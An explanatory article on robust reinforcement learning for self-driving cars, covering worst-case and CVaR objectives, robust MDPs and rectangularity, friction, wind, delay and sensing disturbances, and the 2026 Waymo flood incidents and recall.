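# Robust reinforcement learning for self-driving cars: withstanding environmental disturbances and reducing failures

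## What does it mean to train a car to withstand disturbances?

Robust reinforcement learning is a group of methods for training a controller by trial and error to keep working when conditions differ from those its designers assumed. For a self-driving car, these conditions might be ice, a crosswind, brakes that respond late, or fog in front of a camera. The aim is to make the car fail less often in such conditions without making it drive too slowly in good weather. The field combines reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, with robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to tolerate bounded errors.

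### Learning to drive from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a car learns from rewards rather than from being shown the right action. A learned rule, called the policy, receives a description of the situation, called the state, and returns an action. A simulator then computes what happens next and returns a number, called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

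*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses a small lane-changing task that has all of these parts. The car drives on an empty three-lane road. The state is its position, speed and heading, and the action is an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s² together with a steering angle of up to 20° to either side. The simulator moves in steps of 0.05 seconds and stops after ten seconds, so the policy makes up to 200 decisions. Each drive is called a rollout, or episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Most algorithms discount this sum by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1.

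The designers use the reward to specify what they want the car to do. Here the car earns 3 points per step for being within 5 cm of the centre of its target lane and fewer points further out. Speed adds up to half a point, and hard steering or acceleration subtracts a little. Leaving the road subtracts 5 points and ends the drive. That penalty is less than the car earns in two steps of good lane keeping, so almost all of what it loses in a crash is the reward it would have earned afterwards. This is several hundred points if it leaves the road early and almost none if it does so in the last step. These details matter because nothing else in the training represents a crash.

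Mathematically, the set-up is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, once these are known, earlier states and actions don't affect the probabilities. A real car never has access to its full state, only to its sensor readings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the extension for this case, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the policy works from observations.

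The systems that Li and colleagues review differ in how much of the driving software the policy replaces. In some, the policy picks only the manoeuvre (keep lane, change lane, yield) and a conventional controller carries it out. In others, the policy produces a path or trajectory, or sets the steering angle and acceleration directly. Hierarchical designs train one policy to choose the manoeuvre and another to control the pedals and wheel. The design determines which component has to handle a disturbance. On ice, a policy that steers has to handle a slide itself, while a policy that picks manoeuvres can make a slide less likely, for instance by not overtaking, but relies on the controller below it to handle one that happens.

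Researchers train driving policies in simulators because an unfinished policy learns by crashing. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) names safety and cost as the motives, and lists differences between simulators and the real world in lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other road users. Policies that reach near-human level in simulation do not perform as well on the road. This simulation-to-reality gap is one reason to want robustness, and the survey counts robust reinforcement learning among six kinds of method for narrowing it.

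### The disturbed vehicle

Ma and colleagues write the motion of the car as

x[k+1] = f(x[k], u[k]) + g(x[k], u[k], d[k])

The index k counts time steps. x[k] is the state at step k, and u[k] is the control input, meaning the steering and acceleration the policy chooses. The function f gives the next state under nominal conditions, when there is no disturbance. The disturbance d[k] is any influence on the car that the policy did not choose, and the function g gives the resulting change in the next state. g takes x and u as well as d because the effect of a disturbance depends on the car's state and control input. For example, a patch of ice has little effect on a car moving straight ahead at walking pace but a large effect on one cornering at speed.

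Nobody knows f exactly. The lane-changing task approximates it with a "bicycle model", which merges each pair of wheels into one, and adds a noise term to cover both the model's errors and outside influences. The steering of the team's test vehicle, for example, did not follow commands perfectly, though the training model assumed it would. A late steering response and a gust of wind both give the policy a next state that the model did not predict, so one noise term can reasonably cover both.

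A method also needs limits on d. The permitted range is called the disturbance set, and in this task it allows changes of up to 20% of the maximum acceleration and steering, or 0.6 m/s² and 4°. Any guarantee of robustness holds only inside that set, so it does not cover a steering error of 6°.

### Average, worst case, and the worst few per cent

Once d can vary, a single policy has many possible returns, and the designers must decide which summary of them training should push up. Write R(π, d) for the return of policy π under disturbance d. They can choose between:

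- the average return, E[R(π, d)], with disturbances drawn as often as they naturally occur, which is ordinary reinforcement learning;
- the worst-case return, the minimum of R(π, d) over every d in the disturbance set, where probabilities play no part;
- the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst given share of cases, for example the worst 5%.

CVaR over 100% of cases is the average, and as the share shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case.

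The three differ even on a single bend. A car rounding a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, and its tyres can supply at most friction × g, where g is 9.81 m/s². Its top speed is therefore √(friction × g × r). For a radius of 50 m, that is 19.8 m/s on a dry road with friction 0.8 and 9.9 m/s on ice with friction 0.2. Suppose the bend is icy 1% of the time and the car cannot tell in advance. The reward is the speed in m/s, and a crash scores −100. Any speed between the two limits crashes on ice, and the faster ones earn more in the dry, so the sensible choices are just under each limit, at 19 m/s and 9.5 m/s.

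| Objective | Score at 19 m/s | Score at 9.5 m/s | Better speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 17.81 | 9.5 | 19 m/s |
| Worst case | −100 | 9.5 | 9.5 m/s |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −4.8 | 9.5 | 9.5 m/s |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 13.05 | 9.5 | 19 m/s |

Fast driving has a much higher average reward, at 0.99 × 19 − 0.01 × 100 = 17.81. The crash penalty lowers that average by only one point. But a car driven this way has a 63% chance of leaving the road at least once in a hundred such bends, if each bend is icy or dry independently of the others. Ma and colleagues point to the same effect in ordinary training, where dangerous rollouts are so rare that the expected reward can stay high even with a large penalty for failure.

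Raising the penalty works in this example once it exceeds 931, which is 49 times the reward for taking the bend at 19 m/s. But the threshold depends on how often the bend is icy, and it rises to 9,481 if that happens one time in a thousand. Designers would have to know how often a rare event happens before they could set the penalty, and usually they don't. The penalty also has no effect, however large it is, on a policy update whose rollouts contain no ice. If the bend is icy one time in a hundred and the algorithm updates the policy after every 100 rollouts, that is the case for 37% of updates.

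The worst-case objective puts 9.5 m/s first, and would do so if the bend froze once in a million passes. The car would then give up half its speed on the other 999,999. Nor does the caution stop there. Add to the disturbance set a film of water on the ice, with friction 0.05, and the limit falls to about 5 m/s. Ma and colleagues make this objection to worst-case design in general, that it produces an overly cautious controller. I would put the difficulty slightly differently if the report allowed it: 

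a judgement about likelihood is still there, because somebody has to decide which disturbances belong in the set.

CVaR lies between the average and the worst case. The worst 5% of cases consist of the icy 1% and another 4% in the dry, so 19 m/s scores (−1 + 0.76) / 0.05 = −4.8 and the slow speed does better. The worst 20% includes more dry runs, so the fast speed does better, with a score of 13.05. The preference flips at a share of about 12.5%, and designers have no theory for choosing a share above or below that. Training on CVaR is also inefficient, since at 5% the algorithm discards 95 of every 100 rollouts. Ma and colleagues criticise an earlier method of training on low-percentile rollouts for this reason, and instead use a learned adversary that seeks out the bad cases.

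Better sensing would help more than any of these objectives. A car that recognised the ice in time could take the bend at 19 m/s when the road is dry and 9.5 m/s when it is icy, averaging 18.9 m/s without crashing.

### Origins in control theory

Control engineers were designing for worst-case disturbances long before anyone trained a driving policy. Their main tool is H-infinity control, and *Off-policy reinforcement learning for H∞ control design* (2013) describes its aim as keeping the ratio of output energy to disturbance energy below a set level. "Energy" here means a squared quantity added up over time. For a car in a crosswind, the engineer might add up the squared distance from the lane centre, divide it by the summed squared force of the gusts, and require the result to stay below a fixed number for any pattern of gusts.

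That last condition matters because modelling errors do not behave like random noise. If a car is heavier than its model, the prediction is wrong in the same direction at every step. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (a 2000 conference paper, expanded for a journal in 2005), Morimoto and Doya gave this as a reason to distrust the usual assumption of Gaussian noise, and applied the H-infinity idea to reinforcement learning. They train an "actor", which picks the control input, against a "disturber", which picks the disturbance. The actor tries to raise the total reward and the disturber tries to lower it, but each disturbance also adds its squared size, times a fixed weight, to the total. A disturbance therefore helps the disturber only if the damage it does to the reward exceeds this added amount. If the designers set the weight too low, the problem has no solution.

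Morimoto and Doya tested their robust controller on a simulated pendulum that a motor must swing upright. Both it and a standard controller learned on a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. When Morimoto and Doya raised the weight to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3, the robust controller still got the pendulum up and the standard one failed. On the original pendulum, the robust controller needed more swings than the standard one, so here too robustness reduced performance under the original conditions. The experiment covered only one simulated pendulum and one altered setting, so it showed that the idea could work but little more. Researchers still use the formulation. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) applies it to a quadrotor drone.

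Robust reinforcement learning inherited only part of control theory's approach. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) notes that traditional robust control concerns stability, independent of any reward. A stable controller brings the car back to its lane after a gust, but a robust policy should also make good progress while doing so. Traditional robust control also starts from assumptions about the true dynamics, which a learning method can in principle do without.

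### Robust Markov decision processes

Operations researchers began planning for the worst case because the transition probabilities they estimate from data contain errors. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the optimal policy may be very sensitive to these errors. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming* (a technical report, with a journal version in 2005), uses a robust Markov decision process, which replaces each estimated probability distribution with a set of candidates. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable candidate.

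The set now contains probabilities instead of events, which makes the worst case less extreme. If the designers of the car on the bend know only that the chance of ice lies between 0 and 5%, the worst case is 5%. Driving at 19 m/s then averages 0.95 × 19 − 5 = 13.05, which is still better than driving slowly. Driving slowly becomes better when the upper limit passes about 8%. The value 13.05 is also the CVaR over the worst 20% of cases, because averaging over the worst fifth gives the same answer as letting the probability of any case grow up to fivefold, which here raises the chance of ice from 1% to 5%.

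For longer problems the calculation works backwards through the states:

V(s) = max over actions a of { min over p in P(s, a) of E_p[ r + γV(s′) ] }

V(s) is the best return that the policy can guarantee from state s, P(s, a) is the set of candidate distributions for the next state s′, and r is the immediate reward. Without the inner minimum, this is the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for an ordinary Markov decision process. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, say the minimum adds practically no computation, but in Iyengar's timings on random problems with 500 states, the robust version of one standard algorithm took nearly twice as long.

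Iyengar also measured how much performance a robust policy gives up in problems of deciding when to stop a random process. With sets wide enough for 95% confidence, the robust policy lost about 15% under the estimated probabilities, but its worst-case value was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy. The two policies differed in only a few states. The experiments are small, and Iyengar calls them preliminary, but they suggest that a worst-case policy need not be overly cautious everywhere. The trade-off depends heavily on the size of the set.

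### Rectangularity

The recursion is valid only under an assumption called rectangularity. Researchers call the minimising side of the problem "nature", and rectangularity means that nature chooses the worst case in each state independently of its choices in the others. The name comes from geometry. If two unknowns vary independently, each between its own limits, their possible pairs fill a rectangle, but a link between them restricts the pairs to part of it.

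The unknowns on a road are often linked. For example, a car might take a gentle left-hand bend and then a gentle right-hand one in a steady crosswind from an unknown side. Wind from the left does the most harm in the left-hand bend, because it pushes the car outwards, and wind from the right does the most harm in the right-hand bend. A steady wind blows from only one side, but rectangularity allows it to come from the worse side in each bend, so the policy gives up speed to guard against a change in the wind that never occurs. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) notes more generally that rectangular sets can be very conservative when the same underlying factors drive the transition probabilities.

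A subtler loss on the icy bend is that the car can't learn from the grip it finds. If the bend is divided into ten stretches, low friction is the worst case on each, so the model assumes the whole bend is icy, which is realistic enough. But a driver who found full grip on the first stretch would conclude that the road was dry and speed up. Under rectangularity, grip on one stretch is no evidence about the next, so the car stays slow to the end. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a simple example of how much such evidence can be worth. One of two actions leads to the good outcome, and it is the same one in every round. The best policy without memory chooses at random each round and is right half the time, while a policy with memory can choose at random once, see the result, and be right in every later round.

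Iyengar acknowledged the problem and suggested judging the assumption by how fast conditions change. In a road network, traffic may have shifted by the time a vehicle returns to the same junction, so it is reasonable to assume a fresh worst case on each visit. That may not be reasonable in a data network, where packets return much sooner. By that standard, a car making twenty decisions a second on one frozen road seems more like the data network.

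Researchers keep the rectangularity assumption for computational reasons. Without it, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast on every large instance. Grand-Clément proves this by showing that such an algorithm could also determine whether a network contains a round trip through every node exactly once, a well-known hard problem. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker versions of the assumption. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) lists r-rectangularity among the forms that still permit efficient computation. This version ties the transition probabilities to a small number of shared factors, which for a car could be friction and wind. However, the theory in Grand-Clément's notes covers finitely many states and actions, while the lane-changing policies of Ma and colleagues are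 neural networks that act on continuous positions and speeds. Their training also only approximates the minimum that is computed exactly in the theory.

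## Which disturbances can upset a self-driving car, and how are they modelled?

The control system of a self-driving car runs in a loop. Sensors measure the situation, the policy picks an action, actuators turn the wheels or press the brakes, and the tyres pass the resulting forces to the road. The sensors then measure the car's new situation. A disturbance can enter at any point in this loop, and where it enters determines what the policy can do about it. Ice reduces what the car can physically do, while fog leaves that unchanged but hides things the car should react to.

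| Entry point | Examples | Physical effect | Usual model in a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres and road | water, snow, ice | less force for braking and steering | a lower friction coefficient |
| Body | crosswind, slope, load | a push the policy did not command | an extra force or a different mass |
| Actuators | delay, slow steering motor | a late or incomplete response | often nothing, otherwise a queue of old commands or a cap on steering speed |
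| Sensing | rain, fog, glare, hidden lane markings | wrong or missing observations | random noise on the observed state, or altered camera images |
| Other road users | hard braking, cutting in | less free space than expected | rule-following cars at various traffic densities |

The disturbance term d[k] in the equation of motion covers the tyres, the body and the actuators. It doesn't cover sensing, because a wrong observation changes only the input to the policy. A policy that copes well with crosswinds may therefore have no protection against the observation errors that fog causes.

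### Tyre grip

The friction coefficient is the horizontal force between tyre and road divided by the load on the tyre. In *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*, Müller and Müller report 2,080 full-braking tests at 32 points on roads in and around Berlin. On dry asphalt, they measured maximum coefficients between 0.66 and 1.05, and speed had no significant effect.

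The most useful measurements for winter surfaces come from a Swedish tyre test. Hjort, Bruzelius and colleagues (2023), in *Test av åretruntdäck*, braked one car on 21 models of tyre and recorded the deceleration. The friction values below are those decelerations divided by g, and the last column gives the corresponding braking distances from 20 m/s (72 km/h).

| Surface | Friction | Braking distance from 20 m/s |
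|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.79–1.09 | 19–26 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.70–1.03 | 20–29 m |
| Packed snow | 0.15–0.45 | 45–135 m |
| Ice | 0.11–0.24 | 86–179 m |

The distances follow from an energy balance. The car has to get rid of its kinetic energy, ½mv², and the tyres can remove at most friction × m × g for every metre travelled. The mass cancels, which leaves

braking distance = v² / (2 × friction × g)

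A car braking from 20 m/s needs about 25 m to stop at a friction coefficient of 0.8, 68 m at 0.3 and 204 m at 0.1. Halving the speed divides each distance by four. The distances for snow and ice are less certain than those for asphalt, because Hjort and colleagues measured winter braking only between 25 and 5 km/h, and the table uses the same friction values for higher speeds.

Much of the spread within each row comes from the tyres. In one series on the same ice, a Nordic winter tyre slowed the car at 2.31 m/s² and a summer tyre at 1.12 m/s². On dry asphalt, the winter tyre needed 32% more braking distance than the best summer tyre. Of the three European winter tyres in the test, the best on snow was the worst on ice. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023) also cites an increase in friction of about 8% when tyre pressure drops from 2.5 to 2 bar. A single friction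 value for "snow" in a simulator therefore applies only to a particular set of tyres.

Cars can probably meet lower friction than the lowest value in the table, because the test used ice at −6 to −11 °C and did not include wet ice. Hjort and colleagues compare their results with an earlier test at −3 °C, in which a similar winter tyre had a friction of only about 0.17, against 0.20 to 0.22 on the colder ice.

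A car could adjust its speed if it knew the friction, but friction is hard to estimate from a distance. Ojala and Alamikkotervo (2024), in *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features*, trained neural networks to predict it from Finnish roadside cameras, using optical road sensors as the reference. The sensors' scale runs from 0.09 to 0.82, and the best network had an average error of about 0.11. If the true friction is 0.2, the braking distance is 102 m, but an estimate that is 0.11 too high would give 66 m, and one that is 0.11 too low would give 227 m. A camera on the car might do better or worse than one at the roadside, but with errors this large, a policy could not reliably choose a safe speed on ice.

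### Braking in a bend, and aquaplaning

Braking and steering draw on the same grip. If a_x is the braking acceleration and a_y the sideways acceleration, the tyres can deliver any combination for which

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ friction × g

For example, a car taking a bend of radius 100 m at 15 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 2.25 m/s². On a dry road with friction 0.8, it can brake at 7.5 m/s², or 96% of what it could manage on a straight. On snow with friction 0.3, it can brake at 1.9 m/s², or 64%. At a friction of 0.23, the bend uses nearly all the grip, and even moderate braking makes the car slide.

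In *Traction Adaptive Motion Planning at the Limits of Handling* (2020), a planner that did not adapt to a local drop in grip planned a manoeuvre that needed more tyre force than the road could supply. The car could not turn as sharply as planned and passed closer to an obstacle than intended. It then lost steering control and stopped 7 m outside its lane.

Aquaplaning differs from ordinary wet friction. *Analysis of the water flow inside tire grooves of a rolling car* (2020) explains that water pressure builds up in front of the tyre and carries part of its load, so the area touching the road shrinks. When the water carries the whole load, the tyre loses contact with the road and its friction limit drops close to zero, so it can neither brake nor steer.

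The pressure comes from the water's inertia, so we can roughly estimate the speed at which aquaplaning starts. Water that a tyre meets at speed v can press on it with about ½ × 1,000 × v² pascals. At 23 m/s (83 km/h), that is about 260 kPa, the same as the 2.6 bar to which Hjort and colleagues inflated their tyres. At half that speed, the pressure is a quarter as high. The estimate ignores tread and road texture, which both drain water away. *Rubber friction on wet and dry road surfaces* notes that aquaplaning does not occur when the water film is thinner than the tread depth. This fits *Quantifying Hydroplaning Risk*, which reports films of up to 1.9 mm at two sites in Maryland over a year, and a significant risk at highway speed for cars with worn tyres.

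Most simulators can represent a wet road by lowering the friction a little, which is about right for ordinary rain. When Hjort and colleagues watered their wet track much more heavily, but without creating deep puddles, the results changed by less than 2%. But a constant friction of 0.7 leaves out the combination of water depth and speed at which braking stops working. A policy trained on that value learns that wet roads are slightly worse than dry ones at every speed, and never encounters this loss of braking. The policy has to slow down before it reaches the water, because it can't correct anything once braking has stopped working.

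### Wind, slope and delay

Forces on the car's body are usually much smaller than the forces the tyres can produce, but they can last a long time. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) singles out gales and bridges over wide water as situations where a car meets a large sideways force. A simple calculation shows why duration matters as much as strength.

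A crosswind of 15 m/s pushes on the side of a car with about 540 N, assuming a side area of 4 m² and a drag coefficient of 1. This accelerates a 1,500 kg car sideways at 0.36 m/s². If the car's policy steers back towards the lane centre with an acceleration of 1 m/s² per metre of offset, and counters sideways speed with 2 m/s² per m/s to avoid overshooting, the car drifts until the steering balances the wind, 36 cm from the centre. It stays there for as long as the wind blows.

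A gust of 30 m/s has four times the force, but if it lasts only 0.2 seconds, it moves the car by about 11 cm at most. Five seconds later, the car is back to within about a centimetre of the centre. This calculation treats the car as a point, so it leaves out the way wind also turns the car. In the lane-changing task of Ma and colleagues, which gives full reward only within 5 cm of the centre, the car would miss out on full reward for a few seconds after the gust, whereas the steady wind would reduce its reward at every step.

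The policy in this example cannot remove the 36 cm offset, because it steers straight ahead when the car is at the lane centre with no sideways speed, and the wind then pushes the car off again. Stronger steering would shrink the offset but not eliminate it. To hold the centre, the policy needs information about the wind, which it can get from a stored record of the car's drift over the last few seconds. Persistent disturbances, unlike brief gusts, are therefore a reason to give a policy memory.

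A slope is also a persistent force, and its effect depends heavily on grip. A 5% downhill gradient effectively lowers the friction coefficient by 0.05. For a car braking from 20 m/s on a dry road with a coefficient of 0.8, this lengthens the braking distance from 25 to 27 m. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, it doubles the distance from 204 to 408 m, and on a 10% gradient the car doesn't stop at all. Extra load has less effect on the shortest possible braking distance, because the available friction force grows with the car's mass. But a heavier car slows less under a given braking force, so a policy that has learned how hard to brake in an empty car will brake too lightly in a full one.

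Actuators cause trouble mostly by responding late. A brake that responds 0.2 seconds late adds 4 m to the stopping distance from 20 m/s on any surface, which is a sixth of the braking distance on a dry road and a fiftieth on ice. Late steering can do more harm. If the steering in the crosswind example responds more than about 0.65 seconds late, each correction arrives when the car is already moving back, and the car swings across the lane more and more widely, even without wind.

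Delay also breaks the Markov property. With steps of 0.05 seconds and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the next state depends on commands the policy issued up to four steps earlier. Designers can restore the property by including those commands in the state, and can simulate the delay by holding commands in a queue. To model a limited steering rate, they cap how far the wheels can turn in one step. Many designers leave these effects out. Jalal Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Kamali Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, note that simulated actuators usually have no delay, no play in the mechanism and no variation between motors.

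### Sensing and traffic

Designers often simulate sensing errors by adding random numbers to the state. *Robust Multiagent Reinforcement Learning toward Coordinated Decision-Making of Automated Vehicles* (He, Chen and Lv, 2023) does this for a policy that chooses speeds and lane changes on a highway, adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.00 to the 17 numbers that describe the situation. This takes little computation and needs no model of cameras or weather. If a policy works directly from images, designers have to alter the images, for instance by drawing snowflakes on them.

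Tyre slip can cause sensing errors too. A car can estimate its motion from how fast its wheels turn, but on a slippery road the wheels may spin or lock, so their speed no longer matches the car's. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* warns that this mismatch can disrupt both the car's estimate of its position and the execution of its commands.

Other road users are harder to model as disturbances because they react to the car. If the car brakes, a driver behind may brake, swerve or sound the horn, whereas the wind is unaffected. He and colleagues train and test in SUMO, a traffic simulator, at three traffic densities. Varying the density changes how often the car meets other road users, but not necessarily how they behave.

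The behaviour of other traffic also changes with the weather. On the ice in the Swedish test, a car on the Nordic winter tyre would stop from 20 m/s in about 87 m, and one on the summer tyre in about 179 m. If the first car brakes fully while the second is following 50 m behind, they collide even if the second driver reacts instantly. A self-driving car cannot directly see which tyres the car behind it has. Simulations in which traffic brakes equally well in all weathers omit this danger.

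### Several channels at once

Testing each disturbance separately can miss failures that occur only when disturbances combine. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s and fog limits its view to 60 m. On a dry road it needs 25 m to stop, so it can avoid a stationary obstacle. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3 it needs 68 m, which is still safe in clear air if it can see 200 m ahead. But falling snow can reduce the view to 60 m and the friction to 0.3 at the same time, and then the car hits the obstacle.

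Some simulations combine the channels. In a study of lane-keeping in snow, Jalal Aghdasian and colleagues lower the friction, add artificial snowflakes to the camera images, and randomly remove lane markings. The model is well structured, but its friction values are high. They are 0.6 in training and 0.5 in testing, which the team compares to icy or compacted snow. If these settings correspond to measured friction, the test road has more grip than packed snow gave any tyre in the Swedish test, and at least twice the grip of the ice. A car would stop from 20 m/s in 41 m on the test road, compared with 86 to 179 m on that ice.

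### What independent noise leaves out

The most common shortcut is to treat all these disturbances as noise that the simulator draws independently at every step, usually within fixed limits. Gaussian noise has no strict limit, but only about one draw in 16,000 falls more than four standard deviations from the mean. This model is reasonable for small electrical errors in a sensor or the jolts of a rough road surface, but it leaves out a lot about weather.

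The biggest omission is correlation in time. In the crosswind example, suppose the simulator draws a new sideways acceleration between −0.36 and +0.36 m/s² every 0.05 seconds. Successive pushes mostly cancel, and the car typically stays within about 2 cm of the lane centre, whereas a steady wind at the same limit holds it 36 cm away. Both disturbances belong to the same disturbance set, so a worst-case calculation would account for the steady wind. Random sampling would practically never produce it, since the chance that a hundred draws in a row all push to the left is about one in 10³⁰. A policy trained on this noise may therefore look robust up to 0.36 m/s² even though its training never included a steady crosswind.

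Road grip also persists over time. *Time-Aware Gated Recurrent Unit Networks for Road Surface Friction Prediction* (2019) predicts friction on Finland's E75 from earlier readings, which would make little sense if each reading were independent of the last. A policy can learn to use this persistence by slowing down after a slip, but only if grip also persists in its training.

Missing data is a separate problem from noise. Averaging ten independent readings cuts a slight random error in the measured distance to a lane marking to about a third, but it doesn't help when snow covers the marking. The perception software may then return no line at all, or mistake the edge of a tyre track for the marking and be wrong by a metre for as long as the track continues. Training a policy with noise of a few centimetres doesn't prepare it for either case.

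Grip can also change suddenly. *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* (2023) notes that a winter road can be partly covered in snow, with tyre tracks of clear asphalt or water. If a car brakes with its left wheels on asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and its right wheels on ice with a coefficient of 0.2, the average is 0.5, but the stronger braking on the left also turns the car to the left. A simulator that uses the average gets the braking distance roughly right but does not predict the turn. The bicycle model does not predict it either, because it has no separate left and right wheels.

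Fixed limits can be too wide for one disturbance and too narrow for another. The lane-changing task limits steering error to 4° and acceleration error to 0.6 m/s². At 20 m/s, for a car with 2.7 m between its axles, a steering error of only 0.14° has the same sideways effect as the 15 m/s crosswind, so the 4° limit is nearly thirty times the error needed to represent that wind. But on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car that commands 3 m/s² of braking achieves only 0.98 m/s². This shortfall of about 2 m/s² is more than three times the permitted error, so the limits exclude ordinary ice.

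More realistic models need not be complicated. A simulator can draw the friction and the tyre type once per rollout and keep them fixed, change the friction abruptly at a random point on the road, or remove the lane markings for several seconds at a time. It can draw the friction and the visibility together, so that slippery roads and poor views tend to coincide. For wind, it can make each value depend on the previous one:

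d[k+1] = ρ × d[k] + new noise

With ρ = 0, this is independent noise again. With steps of 0.05 seconds, gusts fade over about half a second when ρ = 0.9 and about five seconds when ρ = 0.99. The value of ρ strongly affects how far the car drifts, and it has to come from measurements of real wind.

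## What failures have disturbances caused on the road?

In 2026, floods trapped or carried off several driverless taxis in the United States, and the national road-safety regulator stepped up an investigation into crashes in glare, fog and dust. A disturbance can lead to a failure in quite different ways:

- loss of physical control, when the car cannot carry out the policy's commands, for instance because its tyres have no grip;
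- failure to perceive, when the car does not detect a hazard, or does not detect that its own sensors are working badly;
- a wrong decision, when the car detects the hazard but chooses an unsafe action;
- a blocking stop, when the car stops to protect itself but obstructs other traffic.

These types can overlap, but a more robust policy would help much more with some than with others. None of the accounts below attributes a failure to reinforcement learning, and they contain little about how the companies trained their driving software.

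### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to the recall report Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Salado Creek then swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

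Waymo describes the defect as a wrong decision in which its cars, on faster roads, might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank, so outsiders can't tell which part of the software was responsible. Perception may also have contributed. The car recognised that the water might be impassable but may not have estimated its depth well.

Slowing down reduces the risk of aquaplaning on a thin film of water, but it makes little difference in deep water, where the car floats. A 2,000 kg car with a floor area of 9 m² floats at any speed once the water is about 22 cm above its floor, if little has leaked inside. It then has no grip and drifts with the current. The car in San Antonio therefore lost control because of the decision to drive on, and no steering or braking could have prevented this once it was afloat.

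On 24 April, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles equipped for driverless operation, all of which Waymo estimated had the defect. Other Waymos had run into trouble in high water before the car in the creek. WPXI reports that on 4 April another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water elsewhere in San Antonio, and that cameras in Austin recorded Waymos driving onto a flooded street and stalling. The chronology in Waymo's recall report begins on 20 April and includes neither incident.

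### Keeping cars away from floods

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which it allows its cars to drive. It tightened its weather limits and changed its maps to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The recall report mentions no change in how a car responds if it still encounters a flooded road.

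Waymo made this change to every affected vehicle on the day of the accident, but a full remedy takes longer. On 11 May, NHTSA noted in its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had not yet supplied one, and required the company to describe it in an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has since done so. On 23 November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) mentioned only the tighter limits and the additional software safeguards that Waymo had said it was working on.

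The interim limits did not keep all cars out of deep water. In Atlanta in May, a month after Waymo introduced them, at least one car stalled with water almost up to its headlights. Another drove a journalist through flooded streets several times and then left her stranded. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. The recall concerned faster roads, which may not have included the Atlanta streets, so it's uncertain whether the limits failed or did not apply there.

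More generally, weather limits are weak because they depend on information from outside the car. Waymo told AccuWeather that it monitors forecasts, alerts and live weather conditions. But a forecast usually covers a whole city or district, while a flood may cover a single underpass, so the company must either withdraw many cars that would have been fine or accept that a few will reach deep water.

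On 18 November, downtown San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain, compared with 66 mm in an average November. According to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), Waymo had watched the storm approach and reduced the number of cars on the road. At least five still got stuck in flooded streets, according to the mayor. Shortly after 11 a.m., Waymo suspended service across the Bay Area until the next day.

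In these failures, the cars seem to have stopped and blocked traffic. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one car that stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk, forcing other drivers to go around it. According to Infobae, a passenger told the San Francisco Chronicle that her car stopped at a flooded junction, where Waymo's operators tried for half an hour before moving it remotely into the right-hand lane. That car could evidently still drive, so it probably stopped because its software halted it, not because water had reached the motor. Infobae describes another car as disabled, which may mean that it had broken down.

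A Waymo car in San Antonio kept driving when it should have stopped. Seven months later, Waymo cars in San Francisco stopped in the way of traffic. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Waymo changed its software between the incidents or whether slower streets and shallower water explain the difference.

On 23 November, Waymo suspended the Bay Area service again, this time before the next storm arrived. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that it had done the same in December 2025 after a flash-flood warning. In the week of the November flood, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways over incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites, and Waymo then stopped using freeways in every state.

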